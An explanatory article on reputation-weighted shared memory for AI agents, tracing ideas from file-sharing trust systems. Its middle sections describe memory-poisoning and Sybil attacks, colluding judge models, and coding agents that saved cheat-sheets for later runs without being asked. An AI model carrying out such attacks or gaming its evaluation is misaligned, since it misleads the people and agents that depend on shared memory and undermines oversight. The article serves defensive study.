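# Weighting shared memory by the reputation of its contributors in multi-agent AI systems

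## Shared memory, poisoned entries and reputation scores

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can search files, run code or send messages as well as produce text. When several agents work on related tasks, developers increasingly give them a shared memory, a store of notes, facts and past experience that each agent can read and add to across tasks. Agents can then reuse what others have already found, but a false note from one agent can mislead all the others. One proposed remedy is to score how reliable each contributor has been and weight its notes accordingly. Designers of file-sharing networks, recommender systems and tools for Wikipedia tried the idea first, and researchers have been adapting it to AI agents since 2025.

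### How a shared memory works

Early multi-agent systems gave each agent its own memory and had the agents exchange messages. According to the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), this led to duplicated work and heavy communication. Later designs used central stores open to every agent, but these became cluttered and had weak access control.

The code-hosting company GitHub runs such a store for its Copilot coding agents. According to GitHub (2026), an agent calls a storage tool when it finds something likely to matter in future tasks. In one example, an agent reviewing a code change notices that the same version number appears in a client library, a server file and the documentation. It writes an entry with a subject, the fact that the three must match, the file and line where each number appears, and a reason for remembering it. When another agent later changes one of the numbers,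 it sees the entry and updates the other two. The feature has been on by default for individual subscribers since March 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026).

Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, represent each write as the writing agent, the content, the scope (who may read it), the time, and the provenance (the record of where the content came from and what has happened to it since). The scope can change later. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) describes a case in which an agent writes an entry, the system later promotes it to the shared store, and a second agent retrieves it there without ever having received a message from the writer.

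Most stores find entries by similarity. A separate model turns each entry into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. When a new task arrives, the system turns the request into a vector too, fetches the few entries with the closest vectors, and places them in the agent's prompt ahead of the task. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a cycle in which the system retrieves from the memory as the last session left it, the agent acts, and the system writes a record of the session back. GitHub's store supplies the most recent entries for a code repository instead of the most similar ones.

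Similarity measures how closely an entry matches the topic of a query, regardless of whether the entry is true. A note recommending a harmful software package is about as similar to the question "which package should I install?" as a note recommending a safe one. Margalit and colleagues point out that stores that only add entries can keep contradictory ones indefinitely, and that an agent that retrieves both has no principled way to choose between them.

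### How poisoned entries get in, and why they last

Memory poisoning means placing false or harmful entries in a memory so that agents later act on them. The attacker doesn't need direct access to the memory. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) studied an outsider who can only plant text in the web pages, emails and documents that an agent reads. They identified four ways this text can enter long-term memory. The text may contain a command to remember something. If the agent's standing instructions tell it to save anything relevant, a plausible false claim is enough. When the agent summarizes a long session, a claim that the attacker has repeated often enough tends to be kept. Some agents also turn a completed task into a reusable procedure, including any bad steps. In one of the paper's examples, a web page states that the user prefers to skip two-factor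 authentication, and the agent stores this as a preference and skips the check in every later session.

Their benchmark, MPBench, contains 3,240 test cases and measures separately whether an attacker's instruction enters memory and whether it later changes the agent's behaviour. Averaged over two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, the instruction reached memory in 50.46% of cases, and 41.05% of the stored entries changed the agent's behaviour in a later session. (The paper calls the first figure the attack success rate, a term that elsewhere usually means the final effect.) HERMES stored the instruction in 66.67% of cases and followed it in 64.70% of those, compared with 34.25% and 17.40% for OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates for each class of attack, then averaging over the classes, gives a complete success rate of about 43% for HERMES and 5% for OpenClaw. Dash and colleagues attribute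 the difference to HERMES saving more freely and loading its memory into every new session, whereas OpenClaw consults memory only when the agent calls a search tool. They ran both systems on a single language model and left out stores shared by several users, so the results provide little evidence of how far an entry spreads between agents.

An ordinary prompt injection, in which planted instructions hijack the agent that reads them, must be in the prompt each time it is used, whereas a poisoned memory entry has to be written successfully only once. O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, quotes David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the firm Conscia, as saying that a planted fact may be "recalled and acted on weeks later" in a conversation that doesn't involve the attacker.

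Yang and colleagues measured this persistence by adding a poisoned passage to one tool result at the start of a series of tasks, without intervening again. The agent carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later task in 14.5% to 45.7% of the series, depending on which of five memory systems it used. When an optimiser tuned the passage to each memory system, the range rose to 30.1% to 71.0%. The poison also spread to new entries, because an agent that acted on the poisoned entry could record what it had done, and that record also contained the instruction. A fuller memory gave some protection because the poisoned entry competed with more entries at retrieval. With around fifty earlier conversations stored, the attack had no later effect with the memory system Letta, but it still worked in 45% of the series with another, Memora.

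Those experiments concern one agent and its own past. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (Ahn and Chang, 2026) gives the most telling results for a team. Three agents debated each question over two rounds. The system stored the transcript whenever the team answered correctly, and supplied the three most similar transcripts when a new question came up. One agent was malicious. It answered an early question correctly but added a false "correction" worded to apply only to a particular later question. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the team then dropped a right answer for the attacker's wrong one in 79.5% of cases. When the same agent made the same claim in the later debate, with nothing planted in memory, the team did so in 18.1% of cases. Even when the experimenters replaced the malicious agent with an honest one before the later question, the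 stored transcript alone misled the team in 60.2% of cases.

The difference seems to arise because the claim appears in the debate as one member's opinion, which the others can question, but appears in the store as part of something the team got right. The team was also harder to mislead on MMLU-Pro, a test whose answers agents can often work out for themselves, where the attack succeeded in 32.5% of cases. Planting the false correction almost never spoiled the early task. In at least 98.5% of cases across the three tests, the team solved a planting question and stored the poisoned transcript, so a reputation score based on the team's results would have risen as the team stored poisoned transcripts.

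Contributors can also add wrong entries when no attacker is involved. Torra and Bras-Amorós (2026), in *Memory poisoning and secure multi-agent systems*, use "poisoning" only for deliberate harm and list defective components as a separate cause of wrong entries. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe an agent that infers a mistaken rule from its past runs, stores the rule, acts on it, and then infers the same mistake again from the record of those actions. Deleting the rule leaves that record in place. With one language model, an agent that kept both records and rules solved 7.2% of the test tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulated science environment, against 20.0% for an agent that kept only records. With a different model, the agent that kept both did better (56.3% against 51.7%), so stored rules don't always hurt performance. In a shared store, one agent's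 errors persist as "historical evidence" for the rest, according to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026).

Some cases look more like misconduct. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which coding agents worked to improve a score. Runs of the model Claude twice saved cheat-sheets for future runs to long-term memory without being asked. The notes had no effect only because the experimenters never reused the directories. An entry can also be true but wrong for its reader. The agents in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) shared a memory across users and sometimes applied one person's preferences to another, despite labels showing whose they were. A reputation score might catch a contributor that is often wrong, whatever the reason, but it can't prevent a true entry from being applied to the wrong user, because the contributor did nothing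 wrong.

### Reputation, and where a weight can act

The obvious alternative is to judge each entry without considering who wrote it, but the evidence so far shows fairly clear limits to this approach. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection filters. The best detected 84.44% of the payloads that contained explicit commands or similar signals, but only 42.50% of those that read like ordinary facts or past experience. GitHub has its agents check each entry against the code it cites. When the company seeded repositories with false entries whose citations pointed to irrelevant or nonexistent code, the agents consistently found the contradictions and corrected the entries. This is a good defence when the code can show whether an entry is true. But a repository's own files may not show whether an outside package is safe to install, and in that case the contributor's record is among the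 few pieces of evidence a reader has.

A reputation is a score for a contributor, computed from its past conduct or from others' ratings of it. It requires an identity that lasts from one task to the next, feedback that gives some evidence of whether an earlier contribution turned out well or badly, and a rule for updating the score from that feedback. On the early version of the auction site eBay, the identity was a screen name, the feedback was a rating of 1, 0 or −1 that buyer and seller could give each other after a sale, and the update rule added each new rating to the score.

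For agents, identity depends on provenance, because a system cannot credit or blame a writer it has no record of. Tracking provenance is feasible. Margalit and colleagues tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service, on 50 chains of entries, each entry derived from the one before, four steps deep, and recovered the correct writers in all 50.

The update rule deserves more attention than it may seem to. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, that feedback is 1 for a good entry and 0 for a bad one, and that

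new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × feedback.

Under this rule, a newcomer that starts at 0.5 needs sixteen good entries in a row to reach 0.9. An agent at 0.9 that starts writing bad entries falls below 0.5 after six of them, if someone notices each one. A faster rule would lower a bad agent's score sooner, but it would also penalize honest mistakes more heavily and let newcomers climb more quickly.

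The score becomes useful once it sets a weight, that is, how much an entry counts. There are four points at which a weight can act:

1. When the system admits an entry. It can refuse or quarantine notes from contributors with low scores. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) describes a system called MS in which a language model scores every proposed entry before it joins the shared pool; a threshold on the writer's reputation could sit at the same gate.
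2. When the system ranks entries at retrieval. If it multiplies similarity by weight, a note with similarity 0.80 from a contributor at 0.9 scores 0.72, well ahead of a slightly closer note, at 0.85, from a contributor at 0.2, which scores 0.17.
3. When an agent combines an entry with rival entries, for instance by adding up the weights behind each answer.
4. When the system permits an action. An agent might read a low-weight note and even mention it to the user, yet be barred from installing anything on the strength of it.

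Intervening earlier is not always better. Refusing to store an entry keeps it out of every later prompt, but can also exclude what an honest newcomer knows. Checking agents' actions instead leaves false entries in memory, where they can still influence an agent's reasoning and be repeated in new entries.

### A running example

Suppose a company's coding agents share notes on which software packages to install. Two honest agents have each written a note recommending package A for a particular job. A third agent, which an attacker has compromised, recommends package B, which is malicious. The honest agents have long, good records and a weight of 0.9 each. The compromised agent has already caused problems and has a weight of 0.2. Another agent that needs a package for the job retrieves all three notes and adds up the weights for each package. Package A gets 1.8 and package B gets 0.2, so the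 agent installs A.

Now the attacker registers four new identities (a Sybil attack) and has each recommend B. None has a record, so the system gives each a default weight of 0.5. Package B now has 0.2 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.2 against 1.8, so the agent installs it.

Without weights, the honest side would have led by two votes to one, and the attacker could have overturned the result with two new identities. With reputation weights, the attacker needs four. That is little protection if creating an identity takes a second and costs nothing. Lowering the default weight to 0.1 raises the number to seventeen, but it also leaves every honest newcomer with almost no influence. The attacker doesn't always have to win the count, either. If the system retrieves only the three most similar notes, ignoring weight, and the attacker words its notes to match the question closely, those notes can fill all three places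 and keep package A out of the prompt.

Four questions come out of this example, and every scheme for weighting a shared memory has to answer them.

The score of 0.9 might belong to an agent, a single note, or the organisation that runs the agent. An agent's score applies to everything it writes, so a reputation earned on naming conventions would count in full when the agent writes about which packages to use. The score would also apply to text the agent only passes on. If an honest agent summarised a hostile web page, the page's content would be weighted by the agent's good reputation (laundering).

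The source of the feedback determines how an attacker can gain reputation. If an entry earns credit whenever the installation succeeds and the tests pass, a package that works as expected but also steals passwords will raise the reputation of whoever recommended it. If other agents supply the ratings, an attacker with several identities can have them rate one another highly.

GitHub's store accepts entries only from the activity of people with permission to change the repository, so an outsider cannot get an identity there just by signing up. Mozilla.ai, which is building a commons of notes for coding agents called cq, plans to weight confirmations by the independence of their sources instead of their number. In its design document, *Architecture*, confirmation by 3 agents from 3 independent organisations carries more weight than confirmation by 800 agents from 2. Under such a rule, the four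 new identities would count for little if they all came from one organisation, and the attacker would have to fake organisations too.

A long good record reduces the number of new identities an attacker needs. If the compromised agent had behaved well until its reputation reached 0.9, as in a sleeper attack, two new identities would have been enough for package B to win by 1.9 to 1.8. On a question where nobody else had left a note, it would have needed none. The cq design counters this by giving every note the same review, whatever its contributor's reputation. A good record therefore does not make it easier to get a poisoned note admitted, but the design also gives up one of the main attractions of reputation, which is that a trusted contributor's notes need less checking.

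## EigenTrust: scoring peers in a file-sharing network

In the early 2000s, people shared music and other files over peer-to-peer networks such as Gnutella, where each user's computer (a peer) both requested and supplied files. No central server checked the files, and attackers answered almost any search with decoys that were broken or mislabeled. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposed scoring peers instead of files, because an attacker who stays on the network can produce a practically unlimited number of fakes.

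eBay's running total, kept by one company, counted a fraudster's rating as much as anyone else's. EigenTrust needs no central company, and it makes each rating count in proportion to the rater's own score. Since that score depends on other peers' ratings in turn, the algorithm has to work out all the scores together.

### From ratings to scores

After each download, a peer records whether the file was satisfactory. Its local rating of a supplier is the number of satisfactory downloads minus the number of unsatisfactory ones.

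The algorithm then normalises these ratings by replacing negative ones with zero and dividing each peer's ratings by their total, so that they sum to 1. If A's ratings are 6 for B, 2 for C and −3 for X, then A gives 0.75 of its trust to B, 0.25 to C and none to X. Without this step, an attacker could give its accomplices ratings in the millions. But A now treats X, which sent it bad files, exactly like a peer it has never dealt with. The resulting scores are also only relative. Awasthi and Singh (2016), in *Absolute Trust*, point out that if every peer offering a file is malicious, a ranking of this kind shows which is best but not that they are all bad.

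To judge a peer it has not dealt with, A asks the peers it trusts and weights each answer by its trust in the peer that gave it. If A's trust in B is 0.75 and B's trust in D is 0.4, A gains 0.3 trust in D through B. A can then ask the peers that those peers trust, and so on. In matrix form, C holds the normalised ratings, with one row for each rater, and t is the list of scores. Each round replaces t with Cᵀt, so a peer's new score is the sum of the trust other peers place in it, weighted by their current scores. Under mild conditions, the scores converge to the same values whichever peer starts. EigenTrust takes its name from the fact that these values form the principal left eigenvector of C.

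The process is like a walk through the network in which the walker chooses each next peer with a probability equal to the current peer's trust in it. A peer's score is the share of time the walker spends there. A ring of attackers who trust only one another would trap the walker, so Kamvar and colleagues added a set of pre-trusted peers:

t = (1 − a) Cᵀt + a p

Here p divides one unit of trust among the pre-trusted peers, and a is the fixed probability that the walker jumps back to one of them at each step. The algorithm treats a peer that trusts nobody as if it trusted the pre-trusted peers. Kamvar and colleagues suggest keeping this set very small, perhaps just the network's designers, and stress that no member may belong to a malicious group. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

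EigenTrust picks a supplier at random, with probabilities proportional to the scores. If peers always downloaded from the supplier with the highest score, that supplier would serve nearly every request it could answer. EigenTrust also reserves a 10% chance for suppliers with a score of zero so that newcomers can build a record. Because there is no central server, several other peers compute each peer's score and settle disagreements by majority vote. The operator of a shared memory could compute the scores itself.

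### A ring of two attackers

Suppose A, B and C are honest agents, and X and Y are attackers who rate only each other. A and C each split their trust equally between the other two honest agents. B gives 0.45 of its trust to A, 0.45 to C and 0.1 to X, perhaps because X once supplied something useful.

With a = 0, every round moves a tenth of B's score to X, and nothing ever comes back. X and Y end up with all the trust in the system, although only one honest agent ever trusted either of them, and only slightly. Making A pre-trusted changes the result:

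| Agent | a = 0 | a = 0.2 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.392 | 0.592 |
| B | 0 | 0.256 | 0.196 |
| C | 0 | 0.249 | 0.192 |
| X and Y together | 1 | 0.103 | 0.020 |

A short derivation gives the general rule. Let R be the ring's combined score, and let L be the trust that leaks into it, meaning each outsider's score multiplied by the fraction of its trust that it gives to the ring. Members of the ring pass all their trust to one another. In each round, then, the ring receives (1 − a) times what it already held plus (1 − a) times the leak. Once the scores have settled, R = (1 − a)(R + L), and therefore

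R = ((1 − a)/a) × L.

With a = 0.2 the multiplier is 4. The leak is a tenth of B's score, or 0.0256, which gives the ring 0.103.

The ring's total share doesn't depend on its size, so an attacker who adds a thousand identities only divides the same 10% among more of them. This doesn't fully protect against Sybil attacks, because each new identity is another chance to win some honest agent's trust. Raising *a* shrinks the ring's share further, but it also concentrates trust in the pre-trusted agent. At *a* = 0.5, A has three times B's score, although B and C have behaved just as well.

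The calculation also shows where the scheme is weak. If B still supplies good files but gives all its trust to X, the leak becomes B's whole score, 0.133, and the ring's share rises to 53%. B's score stays above C's, so B doesn't look suspicious. Choosing a bad pre-trusted agent does similar damage. If q is the fraction of p that belongs to the ring, the formula becomes R = q + ((1 − a)/a) × L. If A and X are equally pre-trusted and B keeps its original ratings, the ring gets 55%.

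### Simulated attacks

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust on simulated networks with about 60 honest peers, three of them pre-trusted. Attackers connected to the best-connected peers and, in some runs, made up 70% of the network. Honest peers also supplied a bad file by mistake 5% of the time.

When the attackers acted separately and always sent fakes, about 10% of downloads were fake, mostly because of honest peers' mistakes. The attackers gained almost nothing by forming a ring. When attackers made up 40% of the network, about 87% of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. This result required the pre-trusted peers, because without them a ring raised its members' scores considerably.

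Attackers spread more fake files when they also supplied some authentic ones. In a network of 53 honest peers and 20 attackers, fake files peaked at 28% of downloads, when the attackers sent authentic files half the time. Attackers were more efficient when they split the roles, with some supplying only authentic files and passing the trust they earned to others who supplied only fakes. For 500 authentic uploads, this group achieved about 5,000 fake downloads, compared with about 2,500 for attackers who each supplied both kinds of file. EigenTrust still did better than choosing suppliers at random.

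Part of the reason is that the local rating is a difference between two counts. A peer that has sent 60 good files and 40 fakes gets a rating of 20, the same as a peer that has sent 20 good files and no fakes. An attacker can therefore keep a positive rating as long as most of the files it sends are good.

Kamvar and colleagues discussed two further attacks without simulating them. In a Sybil attack, the attacker uses many identities to exploit the 10% chance reserved for unknown suppliers, discarding each one after it sends a fake file. This crowds out honest newcomers. Kamvar and colleagues proposed making identities harder to create, for example by requiring a puzzle that a computer can't solve, though this is a much weaker barrier now that AI systems can solve many such puzzles. In the second attack, a peer sends a virus once in every hundred requests and the correct file otherwise. The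 researchers acknowledged that EigenTrust doesn't address this attack.

A later test was less favourable. Suzuki, Tyou and colleagues (2023) simulated an online marketplace with 100 users, including ten attackers who behaved normally for the first 50 of 100 transactions (a sleeper attack). After that, the scores of attackers working alone fell close to zero, while those of attackers working as a ring jumped and then declined. But the ring's scores rose sharply and stayed high when its members cheated only half the time, or when half the attackers were accomplices who sold good products. If the attackers also rated other users honestly some of the time, their scores swung up and down, which Suzuki and colleagues suggest treating as a warning sign. Buyers and sellers in this marketplace rated each other, unlike in the file-sharing network, and the test tracked scores instead of the number of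 people cheated. The results are therefore consistent with EigenTrust reducing the total harm, but they suggest that a high score is poor evidence that a particular contributor is honest.

### Credence: rating the files

A different approach is to rate each file and use reputation only to decide whose ratings to believe. *Experience with an Object Reputation System for Peer-to-Peer Filesharing* (Walsh and Sirer, 2006) describes Credence, which did this on the live Gnutella network. Users voted on whether a file matched its description. When someone searched, their client collected other users' votes on each result and averaged them, weighting each vote by how well that voter's past votes agreed with the searcher's own.

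The weight is a correlation. Let u and v be the shares of commonly rated files that each of two users approved, and w the share that both approved. The weight is

(w − uv) / √(u(1 − u)v(1 − v)).

If two users have voted on ten of the same files, each approving five, and they agree on four approvals and four rejections, the weight is (0.4 − 0.25)/0.25 = 0.6. A user who votes at random gets a weight near zero. One who always votes the opposite way gets −1, so the client uses the reversed votes as evidence. When two users have voted on too few of the same files, Credence multiplies the weights along a chain of intermediaries. Credence has no pre-trusted peers, because each user's chains start from that user's own votes.

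Over nine months, Walsh and Sirer collected about 39,800 votes from more than 1,200 users. In a test with typical searches, users in the largest group of like-minded voters could identify 75% of the decoys they encountered. The other 25% had no votes. The 75% figure may somewhat overstate the system's performance, since the researchers had compiled their list of decoys by examining the most conspicuous files. Of the rated files, 94% had only one vote.

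The data also cast doubt on using what people share as evidence of what they believe. Of the users who had both shared and voted on the same file, 72% were sharing at least one file they had voted against. Many were probably careless about clearing out their folders. EigenTrust would lower such a user's score as a supplier, and therefore give their ratings less weight, even if they were good at recognising fakes.

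Agents sharing a memory could vote on entries, as Credence users voted on files. A contributor's good record would then not make a false entry it wrote later more credible, which is an advantage against sleeper attacks. However, a new entry would have no votes, so the first agents to read it would have no protection. Credence also identified a file by a code computed from its exact contents, so votes applied to every identical copy. But agents often summarise or merge entries, and it isn't obvious which votes the new version should inherit. Voters could also be sleepers. In the strongest attack that Walsh and Sirer explored, the attacker voted honestly on many unimportant files and then dishonestly on a few targets, and some users' clients kept trusting the attacker.

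### Applying EigenTrust to AI agents

To use EigenTrust for a shared memory, agents would rate the contributors whose entries they had used, and each entry's weight would depend on its contributor's score. In the earlier example, the attacker's four new identities would start at zero instead of 0.5 because no trusted agent had rated them, and package A would stay ahead.

Reputation scoring was easier in file sharing than it is in shared agent memory. Someone who opened a decoy could usually see that it was fake, but an agent often can't tell that an entry was false, as with the poisoned transcripts in Ahn and Chang's experiments. A decoy also usually wasted only one download, while a malicious package can do its damage the first time an agent installs it, as in the virus case that EigenTrust leaves unresolved. With such packages, reserving a 10% chance for unknown contributors would be a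 serious risk.

The choice of pre-trusted agents is harder too. Kamvar and colleagues reasoned that a network's designers and early users had little motive to destroy what they had built. Knowing who built an AI agent offers less assurance, because a web page with planted instructions can hijack it. People who rate entries but don't write any seem a safer choice, although their time is expensive. Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) tried something similar in *EigenBench*. They had language models judge one another's answers against a list of values, such as kindness, and ran EigenTrust on the judgments. In one variant, they added two human judges, whose preferences among the models replaced p.

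EigenTrust also assumes that peers who supply good files are good at rating other peers. Awasthi and Singh defend this assumption for peers that aren't competing, while noting that many researchers disagree. Chang and colleagues make a similar assumption about models and values, but think whether it holds probably depends on the value. Kind models are probably better at judging kindness, but plainspoken models may be no better at judging plainspokenness.

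Their test on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, provides some evidence about skill. Fifteen models chose between one another's answers without seeing the correct ones, and the resulting ranking was close to the models' actual order of accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement). This shows that models' opinions of each other contain useful information. The test is weaker evidence for weighting those opinions by score, because the final scores ranged only from 0.048 to 0.076, so the best model's judgments counted at most 1.6 times as much as the worst's. Choosing between two answers to a science question also takes nearly the same skill as answering it, whereas writing a useful note about a software package and noticing that someone else's note is malicious are less similar skills.

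Skill doesn't protect against dishonest rating. Chang and colleagues added up to five colluding models to a group of three ordinary ones, instructing the colluders to put a secret word in their answers and to prefer any answer that contained it. The colluders' scores rose rapidly as more were added, even though they didn't always follow the instructions. Chang and colleagues expect that with a more forceful prompt, the colluders would dominate the ranking once they were a majority. The test had no human judges or other pre-trusted raters to limit the colluders' influence.

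Several recent systems apply similar calculations to markets in which AI agents hire one another. *The Trust Fabric* (2025) proposes a formula of the same type and suggests that it makes scores harder to manipulate through Sybil attacks. But it allows the base trust, the equivalent of p, to be uniform. If an attacker runs eight of ten identities, then q is 0.8 and the attacker holds at least 80% of the trust before any honest agent has made a mistake. ERC-8004, a registry on the Ethereum blockchain, has recorded public feedback about agents since January 2026 that could be used to compute such scores, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026).

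Seliuchenko (2026) reports the most detailed test in *TrustFlow*, which gives each agent a separate reputation for each topic, so that trust earned in finance counts for little in medicine. The simulation had 50 agents and ten search queries, and measured how many of the top five results for each query were agents in the right field. Without an attack, 78% were. Two medical agents that promoted each other lowered this to 74%, a loss of two of the fifty places in the results. Three other attacks didn't lower it, and one of them, by a ring of five finance agents, raised it to 80%. The measure is a weak test of safety, since a malicious medical agent counts as a correct result for a medical query. A more useful result is that two attackers who made 148 spam calls to other agents still ranked only 39th and 42nd by reputation. TrustFlow treats one agent's use of another as an endorsement, which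 is open to the same doubt that Credence's data raised about sharing.

*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) addresses shared memory more directly and doesn't pass trust between raters. An agent's score in a field is the share of its past claims that turned out correct, as decided by outcomes outside the group of agents. When the agent is inactive, the score drifts back towards 0.5, halving the distance every 30 days. For high-stakes decisions, the system uses a cautious estimate, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. Ten correct claims out of ten give 0.72, and a hundred out of a hundred give 0.96. The estimate also separates two records that EigenTrust's local rating treats as equal, giving 0.84 for 20 successes with no failures and 0.50 for 60 successes with 40 failures. Colluding agents gain nothing by praising each other because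 only outside outcomes count, but the system needs an outside source to establish which claims were true.

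## Fake identities and collusion in file sharing: Maze and Tribler

EigenTrust relies on a few pre-trusted peers to limit rings of attackers. Other researchers studied what a file-sharing network can do about fake identities without such peers, and how users collude to gain points or status.

### Why fake identities are hard to exclude

A computer on a network receives only messages from other participants, so it may not detect that two names belong to the same machine. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one attacker can always pose as many participants, except under unrealistic assumptions.

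Members could test each newcomer directly, for example by setting a computational puzzle with a time limit. But an attacker with 500 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can still pass as 500 participants. If the tests take place at different times, the number of fake identities has no limit, because the attacker can reuse the same computer for each test.

Alternatively, the network could accept anyone whom enough existing members vouch for. If ten members are enough, an attacker who gets ten identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker who can pass only one test at a time can get many identities accepted if honest members test at different times. With 1,000 honest members, the attacker can present a different identity to each group of ten and get 100 accepted.

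To prevent all this, participants would need nearly equal resources, everyone would have to test all identities at the same moment, and the number of participants required to vouch for an identity would have to exceed the number of attackers. Douceur considered these conditions impractical in a large network. *A Survey of Recent Advancements in Secure Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2025) still attributes the vulnerability of such networks to the lack of admission control and of a trusted authority. Some systems do rely on an authority, though it can be easy to overlook. A system that identifies members by internet address relies on whoever allocates the addresses, and a change in allocation can weaken its security.

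Participants who can easily create new identities can also use them to escape a bad reputation, a practice known as whitewashing. Friedman and Resnick (2001) showed in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that people can still sustain a good deal of cooperation if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members. They also proved that no other stable arrangement can sustain significantly more cooperation. The drawback is that honest newcomers are treated poorly too, though they have done nothing to deserve it.

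Simone, Škorić and Zannone (2012), in *Flow-based reputation*, want newcomers to get neither an advantage nor a penalty for being new. Both requirements are hard to meet when participants can freely create identities, because one with a bad record can always rejoin and get whatever the system gives an honest newcomer. In the earlier package example, the compromised agent has a weight of 0.2 and newcomers get 0.5, so the agent would gain by starting again under a new name. Scores that recover with time create a similar problem. Under the conflict-resolution scheme described earlier, an inactive agent's score drifts back towards 0.5, so an agent at 0.2 would rise to 0.35 after 30 days.

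### Collusion on Maze

Researchers at Peking University built and ran Maze, a file-sharing network whose central server logged every transfer. *An Empirical Study of Collusion Behavior in the Maze P2P File-Sharing System* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2007) used these logs to search the whole network for collusion. The study covered about a month in early 2005, when more than 161,000 users made over 32 million transfers.

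Users earned 1.5 points for each megabyte they uploaded and lost points when they downloaded. The deduction was 1 point per megabyte for the first 100 MB of a file, falling in steps to 0.1 beyond 800 MB. Users with more points got a better place in the download queue, and those with the most appeared on a public list. Maze's users had voted for uploads to earn more points than downloads deducted, to encourage sharing, so two users could create points by sending files back and forth. A 3 GB file earned its sender 4,500 points, while its receiver lost only 690. One user, whom the paper calls Alice, uploaded the same 3 GB DVD image 29 times.

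Most groups that traded files this way were pairs. Other users created throwaway accounts to download from their main account. A new account came with 4,096 points, enough to download a 3 GB file five times before Maze limited its speed, which would earn the main account 22,500 points. Most throwaway accounts were active for only a day or two. Their owners could have abandoned the main account too, but they would have lost its public standing and list of friends. Yang and Zhang had already found in *An Empirical Study of Free-Riding Behavior in the Maze P2P File-Sharing System* that Maze's incentives worked in general but also encouraged the more selfish users to whitewash their accounts by replacing them with new ones.

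Lian and colleagues built four detectors:

| What the detector measures | What it found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Total data sent from one user to another, divided by the amount left after removing repeats | 148 links with a ratio above 10 | Changing one bit of a file evades it |
| Traffic between two users, as a share of everything the two uploaded | 73 pairs above one half | Misses one-way transfers |
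| Accounts that download from a user, divided by the machines those accounts use | Ratios as high as 7, when most were between 1 and 2 | Misses colluders who use few accounts |
| Largest share of a user's uploads that goes to one machine | Seven users who had uploaded over 50 GB, with more than 60% going to one machine | Needs a reliable way to identify machines |

Some of the behaviour these detectors flag may be innocent, since two friends may share a lot of files and someone who loses a file may download it again. The first detector flagged Ted, the month's biggest uploader, for sending repeated files to eight accounts. But the accounts' internet addresses had little in common, so Ted was probably just popular. Lian and colleagues could not establish users' intentions or always tell which accounts belonged to the same person, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

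They then ran EigenTrust on the same logs, treating downloads as endorsements of the supplier and choosing ten well-known users as pre-trusted. Many of the 14 colluders they had identified got high scores. One of them, Larry, had uploaded 29.7 GB, of which 29 GB went to accomplices. But Ted, a pre-trusted user, had downloaded 734 KB from Larry. This was only 0.6% of Ted's downloads, yet it raised Larry's score about eightfold and moved Larry from 1,905th place to 334th.

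EigenTrust also gave low scores to users who seemed honest. Wayne had uploaded files to 722 accounts on 614 machines, but was in a group whose scores were about a thousand times lower than those of other users with similar uploads. Most of Wayne's downloaders were at the same university. Its users downloaded 5.6 TB from the rest of the network and uploaded only 172 GB to it, so not much trust reached any of them. The fourth detector did better here because all 14 colluders had sent a large share of their uploads to one machine, while the two local suppliers the researchers examined had not.

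A similar check in a shared memory, such as cq's planned rule on independent organisations, would need to avoid EigenTrust's mistake with Wayne. A specialist team whose agents mostly use one another's notes might be very reliable but still receive little trust from outside.

### What "Sybil-proof" means

A better formula offers only limited protection against fake identities. In 2005 Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric reputation system is Sybil-proof, apart from trivial ones such as giving everyone the same score. Traupman, a computer scientist at Berkeley, explains that relabelling the participants in a symmetric system leaves the scores unchanged. An attacker can therefore build a copy of the whole network out of fake identities, with the same links between them. The copy of the most trusted participant then gets the same score as the original, because both have the same pattern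 of links.

Scores calculated from one participant's viewpoint can avoid this problem. If an agent E traces trust outwards from its own dealings, the copied network scores zero, because no chain of real dealings connects E to it. EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers break the symmetry in a similar way, but every participant has to accept the same ones.

Maximum flow is one score of this kind. Each link between participants works like a pipe whose capacity is the amount of trust one participant has in the other. An agent's score is the most that could flow to it from E through all the pipes at once. An attacker can invent links of any size among its own identities, but the flow from E to those identities can't exceed the total capacity of the links to them from honest participants.

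Tribler, a file-sharing client developed at Delft University of Technology, used a system called BarterCast. Peers exchanged reports of who had uploaded how much, and each peer used maximum flow to compute its own scores from them. *The challenge of decentralized marketplaces* (van IJzendoorn, 2017) notes that BarterCast assumed these reports were true, although an attacker could claim large uploads and have fake identities confirm them.

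Even with honest reports, maximum flow has a serious weakness when used for voting. Suppose that E's only link to an attacker has a capacity of 3. The attacker creates a thousand identities and gives each a link of capacity 3 from its own account. E's link to the attacker limits each identity's score to 3. But E computes each score separately, as if the link's full capacity were available each time, so all thousand identities score 3.

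Under Cheng and Friedman's definition, a reputation mechanism is Sybil-proof if no fake identity can outscore the attacker's original identity or outrank someone the attacker could not outrank before. Maximum flow meets this definition. In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) instead add up the scores of all the attacker's identities, and by that measure the attacker's gain under maximum flow has no limit.

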